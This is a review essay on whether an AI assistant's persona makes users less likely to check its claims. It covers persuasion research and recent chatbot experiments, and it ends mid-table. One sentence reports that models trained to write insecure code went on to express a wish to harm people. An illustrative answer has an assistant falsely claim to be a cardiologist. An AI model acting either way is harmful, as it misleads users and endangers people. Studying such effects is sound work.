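# Does an assistant's persona make users stop checking its claims?

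## What an assistant's persona is and what counts as checking a claim

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next words. Assistants usually call themselves "I" and sound friendly, and they rarely sound unsure. Some of their answers are false, but they give them in the same manner as the true ones.

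Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that human-like and expert-sounding language can lead users to mistake polish for reliability. If so, people may be accepting false claims that they would have looked up if a plainer machine had produced them. This idea is easy to believe but hard to test, partly because trusting a claim, agreeing with it and not checking it are easily confused.

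### One claim in four voices

An assistant's persona is the consistent way it presents itself through its role, its tone and how it refers to itself. The claims it makes are separate from its persona. For example, if someone asks whether the way they brew coffee affects their cholesterol, what the assistant says about coffee and cholesterol is a claim, while the tone of its answer is part of its persona.

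| Persona | Answer |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Filtered coffee raises cholesterol less than boiled coffee does. I can explain why if you like. |
| Expert | Speaking as a cardiologist, I can confirm that filtered coffee elevates serum cholesterol less than boiled coffee. |
| Warm | Great question! 😊 Filtered coffee raises your cholesterol less than boiled coffee does, so enjoy that cup! |
| Impersonal | Effect on cholesterol: filtered coffee, smaller rise; boiled coffee, larger rise. |

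All four contain the same comparison, which a reader could look up. The emoji, the compliment and the word "elevates" are style, because they contain nothing to look up. Two phrases are harder to classify. "Speaking as a cardiologist" sets a tone but also makes a false claim about the speaker, and "Enjoy that cup" is friendly but also a small piece of advice. As a rough rule, anything that could be false or bad advice is content.

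Real personas also change content in this way. For *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) wrote a friendly and a scientific version of a conversation about coffee, intending both to convey the same facts. But the friendly version adds that filtered coffee is tastier, and the scientific one adds that the effect varies by individual. The differences are larger in commercial products. OpenAI defines a ChatGPT personality as style and tone, and illustrates this with seven answers to the question "Do ants farm fungi?". All seven answers are yes, but the default version names the species of fungus, and only the "quirky" version mentions that ants farmed fungi in the time of the dinosaurs. The claims a user would need to check therefore depend on the personality.

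In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) first produced a neutral answer and then had a warm chatbot rewrite it, with "Amazing question!" at the top and a friendly offer of more help at the end. This design isolates style better. Even so, participants gave the neutral chatbot an average warmth rating of 4.78, against 5.66 for the warm one, and the researchers took the lower figure as a sign that people already find chatbots fairly warm. In experiments like this, "neutral" means less warm rather than having no persona.

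### Where personas come from

Part of the persona comes from training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to imitate the many kinds of characters in its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant inherits some of its human-like traits from that text, which would explain why Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar.

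In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character by recording the internal activity of three models while the models played 275 roles. They found that the default Assistant sits near one end of the main line of variation, close to roles such as evaluator and consultant. Training seems to hold a model there only loosely. Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own workings moved it away from that end, so the persona may change over a long chat.

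Companies that build products on a model add a second layer to its persona through standing instructions, which the user may never see. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets these companies assign Claude a persona within limits that Anthropic sets. Such a persona can combine several traits. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment, instructed one version to sound like a trusted confidante and its "non-relational" counterpart to be steady, concise and full of "unshakeable confidence", so the two versions differ in confidence as well as warmth.

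Users can also adjust parts of an assistant's persona. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a menu where users can set warmth to more, default or less, with similar controls for enthusiasm and emoji.

### Trust, agreement and checking

Rated trust is how trustworthy users rate an assistant on a questionnaire. Agreement means that a user gives the assistant's answer as their own final answer, whether or not they checked it. Checking is any act that tests a claim against something other than the assistant's word, such as opening a source, searching the web, or asking a colleague or a different chatbot. A check can still give the wrong result, since people misread sources and some sources are mistaken.

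Asking the same assistant "Are you sure?" does not count as checking here, because the reply comes from the assistant being tested. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, by contrast, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, and counted only requests to the assistant for evidence or confirmation as "checking". The chat logs do not record clicks or outside browsing, so they could not count checks made elsewhere. A user who opened a new tab, confirmed the answer and carried on chatting would be classified as "accepting".

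Overreliance is agreeing with the assistant when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its answer when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance more broadly, to include letting the assistant make decisions that people should have made themselves. The advantage of the narrow definition is that an experimenter can plant a known error and count how many people accept it. An experiment needs to count both failures, because a persona that nobody believed would eliminate overreliance but maximize underreliance. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

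Studies disagree about whether people who trust an assistant check it less. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 frequent chatbot users whether they generally trust a chatbot's answers and whether they double-check before acting. The correlation was .01, with a 95% interval from −.15 to .17. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the sample was mostly students, many of them in computing, and each attitude was measured with a single question. People may also misreport how much they check. Yazan and colleagues logged browsing with a browser extension and found that participants with higher trust were clearly less likely to visit other websites. Given these conflicting results, rated trust is not a reliable measure of checking.

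Agreement with a claim is also an unreliable measure of whether users checked it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that measures of outcome alone cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". In an invented example, 100 users see a false claim from a neutral assistant and another 100 see it from a warm one. In each group, 40 users check the claim, and 90% of those who don't check agree with it. Among those who check, 20% still agree with the neutral assistant and 40% with the warm one. In total, 62 users agree with the neutral assistant and 70 with the warm one, even though the same number checked.

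| | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Check the claim | 40 | 40 |
| Check, and agree anyway | 8 | 16 |
| Do not check, and agree | 54 | 54 |
| Total who agree with the false claim | 62 | 70 |

Overreliance rises from 62 to 70, but people check just as much. The difference comes entirely from how they use what they find. Perhaps they give a likeable assistant the benefit of the doubt when a source contradicts it.

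The same rise could also have happened because fewer people checked. If those who still checked behaved as they did with the neutral assistant, each person who stopped checking would add 0.7 (0.9 minus 0.2) to the expected number who agree. Eight more people agreeing would then take between 11 and 12 fewer checkers. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell the two cases apart, but they need different fixes. A more prominent link to the source might help if fewer people are checking, whereas in the first case people are already following the link.

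Yazan and colleagues observed something like the first world in an experiment. Participants agreed more often with the warm chatbot when it was wrong, but the researchers detected no effect of warmth on whether participants consulted other sources. The resemblance is loose because the extra agreement may have come partly from people who never checked.

### When not checking is reasonable

Leaving a claim unchecked is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an assistant gets shop opening hours wrong one time in fifty, and a wrong answer wastes half an hour on a trip. Trusting the assistant then wastes 36 seconds on average, so a check that takes a minute isn't worthwhile. A drug dose with the same error rate is worth checking because a mistake could do much more harm.

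Formal models build on this comparison. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats verification as something one buys in increasing amounts: a little effort catches the glaring errors, while the rest take recomputation, outside sources or an expert, and cost more. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) sets out 74 scenarios of working with an unreliable partner, and in 32 of them the best choice is to skip the test. In one, a test costs 0.30 and reduces the expected loss by only 0.046. Six of the seven language models in that study paid for it anyway. (The decision-makers there were all AI systems, so the result says what a good choice would be, and nothing about how people choose.)

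In these models, persona can affect checking because how much a person checks depends on the error rate they believe the assistant has, which may differ from the true rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that a lower believed error rate leads to less checking, whatever the shape of the curve that relates checking time to errors found.

Suppose a user is deciding how long to check a claim. Let q be the chance that the claim is false, L the harm from acting on a false claim, and c the effort of a minute's checking, measured in the same units as L. If t minutes of checking leave a fraction e^(−λt) of errors undetected, where λ is the rate at which checking finds errors, the expected total of effort and harm is ct + qL·e^(−λt). This is lowest at t = (1/λ)·ln(λqL/c), provided q is high enough to make any checking worthwhile. At that t, the share of all claims that are false and go undetected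 is c/(λL). This share doesn't depend on q, so a user who knows that an assistant makes fewer errors will check less and let through the same number of them.

If the user believes the error rate is b when it is really q, the share of claims that are uncaught errors becomes (q/b)·c/(λL). A manner that halves the believed error rate without changing the true one therefore doubles the errors that get past. With a true rate of 4%, λ of 0.5 per minute and a loss worth 200 minutes, a well-informed user checks for about 2.8 minutes and misses errors in 1 of every 100 claims. A user who believes the rate is 2% checks for about 1.4 minutes and misses errors in 2 of every 100. The second user makes a sensible decision from a bad estimate, and the resulting work is faster and worse, as *Counting the Bandages* predicts for induced over-trust.

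Anthropic offers a different test, in which acceptable reliance is what a person "would endorse on reflection". Most people would endorse accepting an assistant's answer about opening hours without checking it, but they would probably be less willing to endorse skipping a check because the assistant used an emoji.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about persona can now take a form that evidence could damage.

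1. Persona changes how credible or likeable the assistant seems.
2. That impression takes the place of scrutiny, the mental effort of judging a claim on its merits.
3. Users therefore check less and accept more false claims.
4. The effect is large enough, and separate enough from content, that changing the persona would help.

A questionnaire could threaten premise 1. If users notice that one assistant is chattier than another but rate the two the same on credibility and liking, the argument fails. More likely, they will like the chattier assistant more but find it no more credible. That result is consistent with premise 1 but makes premise 2 harder to defend, because liking an assistant is a weak reason to believe its claims about, for example, cholesterol.

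Researchers can't observe scrutiny directly, so the evidence on premise 2 has to be indirect. Persuasion researchers vary the quality of the arguments. If users of the warm assistant distinguish well-supported answers from poorly supported ones as sharply as users of the neutral one do, their scrutiny is intact. The premise could also fail in a subtler way, because people may treat an expert manner as one piece of evidence among others and give it too much weight. They would then be misjudging the assistant while still thinking about the claim.

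Premise 3 joins two outcomes with a "therefore", but in the 100-user example the second happens without the first. Evidence against the checking half would be a log of people's actual behaviour that shows equal checking under both personas, precisely enough to rule out a difference that matters. The null result from Yazan and colleagues does not meet that standard, because their estimate for visits to ordinary websites leans towards less checking under the warm chatbot and has a standard error larger than the estimate itself. A persona might also lead people to check more, and the argument does not settle which persona is the risky one. Degachi and colleagues, for example, expected their scientific persona to draw fewer clicks on sources than the friendly one.

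Premise 4 would fail if the persona's effect on checking vanished once two versions of an assistant carried the same claims, length and sources, or if it were trivial compared with the effects of stakes, time and habit. A further difficulty is that a developer who retrained an assistant to be less warm might also change what it asserts. According to Marks and colleagues, training a model on one narrow behaviour also shifts the rest of its character. For example, models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people.

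Removing a persona that makes users more likely to agree can also make them accept fewer true claims. Suppose a persona raises agreement by 8 percentage points whether the assistant is right or wrong, and the assistant is wrong 5% of the time. Over 1,000 claims, removing the persona would lead users to accept 4 fewer false claims and 76 fewer true ones. Whether that helps depends on how much harm accepting the 4 false claims would have done.

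## How impressions of a source can replace scrutiny of its message

Premise 2, that an impression of the assistant replaces scrutiny of its claims, comes from research on how people persuade one another. Psychologists showed in the 1950s that the same text persuades readers more when it carries a trusted name. According to well-known theories, the name also makes readers think less about the text, but the evidence on this is more limited than the theories' fame suggests.

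### The same article under two names

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave a history class at Yale booklets of four short articles on current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each article was attributed to a trusted source in some booklets and a distrusted one in others. For the submarine article, the sources were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students had rated trustworthy, and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Only 61 attended all three sessions.

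Immediately after reading, opinions had moved towards the article in 23.0% of cases when students trusted the source and 6.6% when they did not, after subtracting those that moved the other way. The effect varied a lot by topic. The net change was 36 percentage points larger with Oppenheimer as the source than with *Pravda*, but on the future of movie theaters it was slightly larger with a gossip columnist than with *Fortune* magazine.

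The students absorbed the articles about equally well, answering 84.0% of factual questions correctly when they trusted the source and 81.5% when they distrusted it. The source was named at the end of each article, so many students presumably read the arguments before they knew who had made them. The source is therefore very unlikely to have stopped them from reading, but it did change how they judged the arguments. Among students who had not agreed beforehand, 50% thought the facts justified the conclusion when the source was trusted, compared with 37% when it was distrusted.

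Four weeks later the difference in opinion had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source. They also noted that they had no neutral source for comparison, so they could not tell whether the trusted sources had made the message more persuasive or the distrusted ones had made it less so. The distinction matters for assistants because the worry is that a persona adds trust, and few people distrust ChatGPT as they would *Pravda*.

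### Two routes to an opinion

In later experiments, expert sources usually persuaded people more, but sometimes they made no difference or even persuaded people less. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) tried to reconcile these results in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. They assume that people want correct opinions but vary in how much thought they can or will give a message. They call this thought "elaboration", meaning that people examine the arguments using what they already know about the issue.

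In the model, a person's response to a message depends first on whether they have both the motivation and the ability to think about it. Motivation is higher if the issue affects them, and ability depends on things like knowledge, time and freedom from distraction. Someone who has both will examine the arguments (the central route). If they have mostly favourable thoughts and remember them, their opinion moves towards the message, and the change tends to last and to guide what they do. Someone who lacks either may rely on a peripheral cue, such as an expert source or a long list of arguments. Their opinion may move too, but the change is more fragile. If they find no cue, they keep the opinion they had.

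The peripheral route can still involve hard thinking. A student who hasn't studied for a multiple-choice exam may work out which answers the examiner probably made correct, without considering the subject. Similarly, a user might think carefully about how reliable chatbots are in general but never consider the claim about cholesterol.

The two routes are the ends of a scale, and cues have more influence as scrutiny falls. In this account, a person who is already thinking little relies on a cue, whereas premise 2 requires the cue itself to reduce the thinking. Petty and Cacioppo's model also allows for that, since a feature of the source can serve as a cue, act as an argument, or change how much people think. Because these roles are different, evidence that expertise works as a cue is not evidence that it reduces scrutiny.

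### Thinking until one is confident enough

The heuristic-systematic model explains more clearly how a cue could reduce thinking. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways of processing a message. In systematic processing, people work through the arguments, while in heuristic processing they apply a rule of thumb such as "people generally agree with people they like". Other researchers have described similar shortcuts, in which people judge a speaker's knowledge by the speaker's confidence (the confidence heuristic) or a statement's truth by its familiarity (the truth effect).

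Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explain when people rely on a rule of thumb and when they examine the arguments. People prefer whichever takes less effort, but they also want a certain level of confidence in their judgement, called the sufficiency threshold. If a rule of thumb gets them to that threshold, they stop. If it doesn't, and they are able to think further, they examine the arguments until they reach it.

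Suppose a user is 75% sure of an answer given plainly and 92% sure of the same answer given by an expert persona. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a persona could raise a user's confidence without changing the answer.

| Question | Confidence wanted | After the plain answer | After the expert answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop opening hours | 70% | Stops | Stops |
| Whether a used car is overpriced | 90% | Keeps thinking | Stops |
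| Drug dose | 99% | Keeps thinking | Keeps thinking |

Persona changes scrutiny only for the car. This differs from the simpler idea that cues do most harm when people care least, because a user who cares very little would not have scrutinised the plain answer either. It also resembles the formula for checking time in the previous section, where people who believed the error rate was lower checked for less time. But the gap is a feeling, and asking the assistant "Are you sure?" might close it just as well as consulting an outside source.

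A source can influence people even when they think carefully about its message. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) gave people a description of a fictional telephone answering machine and told them that it came from either *Consumer Reports* or a Kmart leaflet. People who believed their opinion hardly mattered followed the source, regardless of the quality of the arguments. Those who believed it mattered followed the arguments when these clearly contradicted the source. But when the description mixed good and bad arguments, the source affected how this second group interpreted it. Many of an assistant's answers presumably contain some claims that are better supported than others, so even an attentive user may read them generously.

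### Expertise when an issue is remote

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) ran the best-known test of the two routes, reported in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played 145 University of Missouri students a recording proposing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Some students heard that the change might come the following year, and others that it would come in ten years, after they had left. The proposal came from either a commission led by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. It contained either eight strong arguments, with statistics, or eight weak ones. One of the weak arguments was that a friend of the author had taken the exam and now had a prestigious job.

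Chaiken had earlier varied the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that people can count arguments without thinking about them, so they kept the number at eight. The table gives the students' average attitude to the exam on a standardized scale, where higher scores are more favourable. The last row gives the difference in average attitude between strong and weak arguments.

| | Next year, expert | Next year, school class | In ten years, expert | In ten years, school class |
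|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |
| Difference | 1.02 | 1.19 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

When the exam might affect the students, the expert source added only about 0.1 on average, and strong arguments added 1.1. When the exam was ten years away, the expert source added 0.7 and strong arguments added 0.3.

This pattern is probably real, although several of the individual tests behind it are weak. The finding that expertise counted for more when the exam was remote only just reached significance. In Chaiken's first experiment, with likeable and unlikeable university administrators, the averages formed a similar pattern, but the two interactions that would have confirmed it were not significant (p-values of about .25). Her second experiment, with 80 students, found a significant interaction. When a change to the university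 calendar was remote, one argument from a likeable administrator moved opinions by 4.68 points on a 15-point scale, while five arguments from an unlikeable one moved them by 2.18. When the change was close, the five arguments were slightly more persuasive. Outside the laboratory, Verplanken (1991), in *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, studied adults' responses to information about the risks of burning coal for electricity, and found that credible sources were more persuasive only for people who were less involved in the issue and enjoyed thinking less.

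A minor result of the exam experiment was that students judged the source largely by its message. When Petty and colleagues asked how qualified the author was, the prestigious commission raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8 on an 11-point scale, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. Users in chatbot studies may likewise rate one assistant as more credible than another because its answers were better. Premise 1 requires the ratings to differ even when the content is the same.

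### Strong arguments, weak arguments and persona

Researchers can also test premise 2 by varying the quality of the arguments, as the exam experiment did. A persona that only adds persuasion should raise agreement with strong and weak arguments alike, while one that replaces scrutiny should narrow the gap in agreement between them. The table below uses invented data for an assistant that gives some users a well-supported answer and others a badly supported one.

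| Assistant | Agree when arguments are strong | Agree when arguments are weak | Gap in points | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 40% | 30 | 55% |
| Persona that adds persuasion | 80% | 50% | 30 | 65% |
| Persona that replaces scrutiny | 72% | 58% | 14 | 65% |
| Persona that prompts scrutiny | 78% | 34% | 44 | 56% |

Average agreement is the same for the persona that adds persuasion and the one that replaces scrutiny, so researchers could not distinguish them from averages alone. In a study that used only weak arguments, agreement would rise under both. The persona that prompts scrutiny would seem to have almost no effect if researchers looked only at the average, although it makes users much better at telling good answers from bad.

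The percentage-point gap between agreement with strong and weak arguments can mislead when agreement is already high. Suppose users agree with strong arguments 90% of the time and with weak ones 60% of the time, and a persona triples the odds of agreeing with either. Agreement rises to 96% and 82%, which halves the gap even though users weigh the arguments as before. Comparing odds is safer. With the plain assistant in the table, the odds of agreeing are 3.5 times as high for strong arguments as for weak ones. The ratio is 4 for the persona that adds persuasion and only 1.9 for the one that replaces scrutiny.

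The exam experiment doesn't quite pass this test. When the exam was far off, strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones by 0.52 if they came from the school class and by 0.15 if they came from the expert, which looks as if expertise replaced scrutiny. But Petty and colleagues reported no significant interaction between expertise and argument quality. With about 18 students in each group, the standard error on the 0.37 difference between those two effects would be roughly 0.4, so it could easily be chance. The experiment supports the claim that people rely on expertise when they have little reason to think about the arguments, but it doesn't establish whether expertise makes them think less.

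Most chatbot experiments can't settle this either, because they give every group the same content. This helps isolate the effect of style, but it tests only one level of argument quality. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), an assistant argued against expert advice on flood defences for a fictional city, using the same prepared arguments for all 407 participants. A neutral assistant that did not tailor its explanations to the user's background was the most persuasive, and warmth on its own reduced persuasion. Perhaps participants found the warm assistant less credible. Or perhaps its emojis and praise made them wary, so they examined the arguments more closely and found them weak. A second set of arguments, clearly better or clearly worse, would have helped to separate these explanations.

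Comparing how users respond to right and wrong answers can test their scrutiny only if they can spot an error from the answer itself. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for true and false answers to two-option puzzles. Students in a pretest had scored 47% on these puzzles, close to what guessing would produce. Chatbots had little advantage when they argued for the true answer. If users can barely tell true answers from false ones, a persona can hardly reduce the difference in how often they accept each, even if it makes them check less.

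### One process or two

Some psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of processing. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that a source and an argument are both evidence. "An expert recommends it" and "it raised test scores" each support a conclusion, if one accepts that experts are usually right or that test scores matter. On this account, the classic experiments used short, easy information about the source and long, difficult arguments, so people with little motivation relied on the easier evidence. Kruglanski and Thompson found that when the information about a source was long and complicated, it influenced involved people more than uninvolved people.

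The exam experiment fits this description because it had one line about the source and eight developed arguments. So does an experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, in which students learned that 80% of their fellow students supported or opposed new exams. Students whom the exams would affect scrutinised this cue, giving the figure more weight if it came from a poll of 1,000 than from a poll of ten. The other students followed the figure regardless of the poll's size.

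If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, premise 2 needs rewording, but persona is still a concern, because users would rely too much on whatever evidence takes the least effort to process. The comparison of strong and weak arguments would still show whether they had neglected the rest of the evidence. The remedy would change, because people who treat persona as evidence might rely on it less once they learn that an assistant sounds equally expert when it is wrong.

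Another difficulty is that the same cue can increase scrutiny. Petty and colleagues mention an experiment in which rhetorical questions made people think more about a message that didn't concern them but disrupted their thinking about one that did. In Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, a highly credible source helped, hindered or made no difference to persuasion, depending partly on what people thought beforehand. This flexibility makes the two-route model hard to refute, because researchers can call warmth a cue if it raises agreement and say it prompted scrutiny if it lowers agreement. They can test the model's account of persona only if they state in advance which users they expect to think about the message and then measure whether those users do, for instance by recording reading time, as Chaiken did.

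### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that listeners actively guard against misinformation by judging whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether a claim fits with what they already believe. Their argument is partly evolutionary. If speakers could mislead listeners at will, listeners would do better to stop listening, and human communication could not have lasted. Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that propaganda and advertising mostly fail to change minds and that people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

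People judge whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and they compare claims with what they already believe. This is a serious objection to any theory in which people believe whatever sounds nice. But they judge the speaker by signals that an assistant's persona can supply. Among people, these signals are hard to fake, because few can talk like a cardiologist without having studied medicine, and those who try risk their reputation. An assistant can produce the same signals easily, whether or not it is right. Comparing a claim with existing beliefs is also a weak safeguard when users are asking because they don't know the answer.

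The experiments by Jones and colleagues support both sides. Participants discussed five puzzles with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one only 21%. Without this feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the one that was always right. True claims also had an advantage over false ones when participants were already very confident in their own answer, as one would expect if people compare claims with their beliefs.

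The researchers told participants not to consult outside sources, so these results describe people who could not check. The older persuasion experiments have the same limitation because none gave people a source to open, and Hovland and Weiss described their students as a "captive audience". These experiments are evidence about how people scrutinize messages and whether they agree with them, so any conclusion about checking is an inference.

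### How large source effects are

*The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 datasets that measured attitudes at least twice after a message. Credible sources were more persuasive than less credible ones by an average of 0.42 standard deviations at first and 0.23 later, typically after about two weeks. With a difference of 0.42, a random person who heard the credible source would be more persuaded than a random person who heard the other about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if credibility had no effect.

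The average conceals large differences between audiences. These are the figures, in standard deviations, from a slightly different statistical model:

| Audience | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

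Knowledge reduced the source's influence only among people who had no prior attitude, which limits the general claim that people rely on cues whenever they can't think a message through. That limit is less reassuring for assistants, because someone who asks how coffee affects cholesterol probably has no opinion and knows little about it, so the source is more likely to sway them than someone who knows the subject. Source effects fade, but people often act on an assistant's answer the same day.

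Still, 0.75 is probably too high an estimate for persona. Kumkale and colleagues included only studies in which people clearly saw one source as more credible than the other, and some of the contrasts were as extreme as Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. Two personas of the same assistant differ much less, as the warmth ratings in *The Decision to Verify* showed.

Attempts to replicate the underlying theory have had mixed results. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a joint project of many universities, failed to reproduce a finding closely related to the two routes, that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of arguments. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) attributed the failure to the procedure and reproduced the effect with one they considered better. The effect may be real but sensitive to the choice of messages and measures, which makes it hard to apply to chatbots, where both are new.

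### From human sources to machines

All of this concerns human sources, and it applies to assistants only if people react to a machine's manner as they would to a person's. Nass and Moon defended a version of this assumption in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), a review of experiments in which people applied social rules to computers. In one, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if they were being polite to it. In another, people thought the same news and entertainment clips were better when they watched them on television sets labelled as specialists in news or entertainment. Nobody in these studies believed that the machines were human. Nass and Moon argued that social cues trigger habits that people apply without thinking, which is close to the idea of a peripheral cue.

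The label on the television is the closest of these to an expert persona, since it persuaded people without telling them anything about the clips. But the basis for this research now looks less secure. Heyselaar, in *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (2023), repeated the politeness experiment and found that people no longer treated the computer as a social partner. She suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. If so, people might respond socially to chatbots today but stop as chatbots become ordinary. The response might also persist, because chatbots, unlike desktop computers in the 1990s, can hold a conversation.

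Sundar proposed a different rule of thumb, the machine heuristic, in which people assume a machine is accurate and unbiased because it is a machine. Sundar and Kim (2019) found in *Machine Heuristic* that people who believed this more strongly were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine travel agent than to a human one.

If people apply social rules to assistants, a friendly or human-like persona should make them less critical. But if they trust assistants for being machines, an impersonal persona should have that effect, and adding human touches might even weaken it. Jones and colleagues found that participants followed chatbot advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, which fits the machine heuristic, but the chatbots may have argued better. In another of their experiments, conversations with a chatbot persuaded people far more than a hint that only stated the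 chatbot's answer, so the machine label cannot explain everything. To separate the effect of the label from that of the argument, a study would need to give people identical text under a human name and a machine name, using both strong and weak arguments.

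## Expert roles, technical language and confident wording

An assistant can sound authoritative by claiming an expert's role, using technical vocabulary or expressing certainty. The expert answer about coffee in the first section claimed a role ("Speaking as a cardiologist"), used technical vocabulary ("elevates serum cholesterol") and expressed certainty ("I can confirm"). Researchers often combine these under one label, although people may react to them differently.

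A claim to an expert role is true or false regardless of what the answer says, so a law can ban a false credential more easily than a technical style. Confident wording implies that an answer is likely to be right, and anyone with enough of the assistant's answers can check whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Readers also infer a role from technical vocabulary, even when the assistant doesn't claim one. In a pretest by Degachi and colleagues, people chose the role that best suited each of two chatbots, neither of which claimed one. They chose "health expert" in 28 of 42 cases for the chatbot with a scientific style and in 11 of 44 for the friendly one.

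There is little evidence on the effect of roles alone. Degachi and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro, Linder and Neyens (2023), in which users found a health chatbot less usable when it presented itself as a nursing student than as a nurse or doctor. In another, by Nißen and colleagues (2022), younger people bonded more with distant, expert-like chatbots, while older people preferred ones that resembled a peer. Neither usability nor bonding shows whether users check a chatbot's claims. Referring to outside experts can even backfire. Lupetti and colleagues (2023) found that users were less likely to call an agent competent when it referred to professionals at a local hospital.

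### A scientific chatbot and a friendly one

Degachi and colleagues logged clicks on sources to see whether an expert manner affects how users check claims. They analysed data from 57 people recruited online in the EU and UK. Each participant read a scripted chat about coffee and heart health, pressing a button to send each of three questions. Participants were randomly assigned to see either a scientific or a friendly persona. The scientific one gave percentages, named researchers, cited a dietitian with her qualifications and used terms such as "cytochrome CYP1A2". The friendly one used emojis, jokes and phrases like "Isn't that cool?!"

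Each reply linked to two pages, one styled as a scientific journal and the other as a popular website. The linked pages were all accurate, but one of the three replies contained an error. For example, the chatbot told some participants that the threshold for heavy caffeine intake was 600 mg a day instead of 400. Participants then answered one true-or-false question about each reply, with a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers predicted that people would click less, agree more and score worse with the scientific persona.

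Most people (38 of the 57) never opened a link to a source. Persona did not predict how many different links people opened, but it did predict how often they loaded source pages, counting repeat visits. As the researchers had expected, people loaded these pages more often with the friendly persona. But people with low health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) clicked more with the scientific persona.

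The researchers detected no difference in agreement, accuracy or rated trust. Each rating in the table can range from 3 to 15, and 9 is neutral.

| Average rating | Friendly | Scientific |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 11.45 | 11.39 |
| Benevolence | 10.10 | 10.64 |
| Trust | 9.59 | 9.93 |
| Risk | 8.45 | 7.89 |

The competence ratings are almost identical, which is some evidence against premise 1, that persona changes how credible an assistant seems. But with about 28 people per group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was roughly 0.75 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.42, the average that Kumkale and colleagues found for credible human sources.

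The agreement measure was also noisy. Some participants read a correct reply and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Another, who read the false 600 mg figure, reasoned that 500 mg was "near that" and reached the right answer by accident.

### How much the page loads can show

Page loads were the only behaviour on which persona alone had a detectable effect, and that result is fragile. Participants averaged 3.56 loads, or about 203 in total. Four people loaded pages more than 20 times each, accounting for at least 84 of the 203. With only six pages available, most of their loads were return visits. These might reflect careful cross-checking, but some participants reported trouble moving between tabs. Chance alone would put at least three of the four heavy users in the friendly group about 31% of the time.

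The statistical model makes this worse. Degachi and colleagues used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. It assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their average after accounting for other factors. The raw variance was 16 times the average. The other factors explain some of that, but if the remaining variance was even twice the average, the persona result would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level.

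The persona coefficient was −71.188. Coefficients in this kind of model are logarithms, so taken alone it would mean that the scientific persona multiplied page loads by about 10⁻³¹. It applies only to someone with high health literacy who scores zero on both of the study's scales of attitude to AI, acceptance (A) and fear (F). For other people with high health literacy, the logarithm of the ratio between the two personas is −71.2 + 65.1A + 52.4F. The size of these numbers suggests that the scores run from 0 to 1. If so, the model implies the following:

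| Score on both attitude scales | Page loads with the scientific persona, relative to the friendly one |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.001 times as many |
| 0.60 | Half as many |
| 0.65 | 175 times as many |

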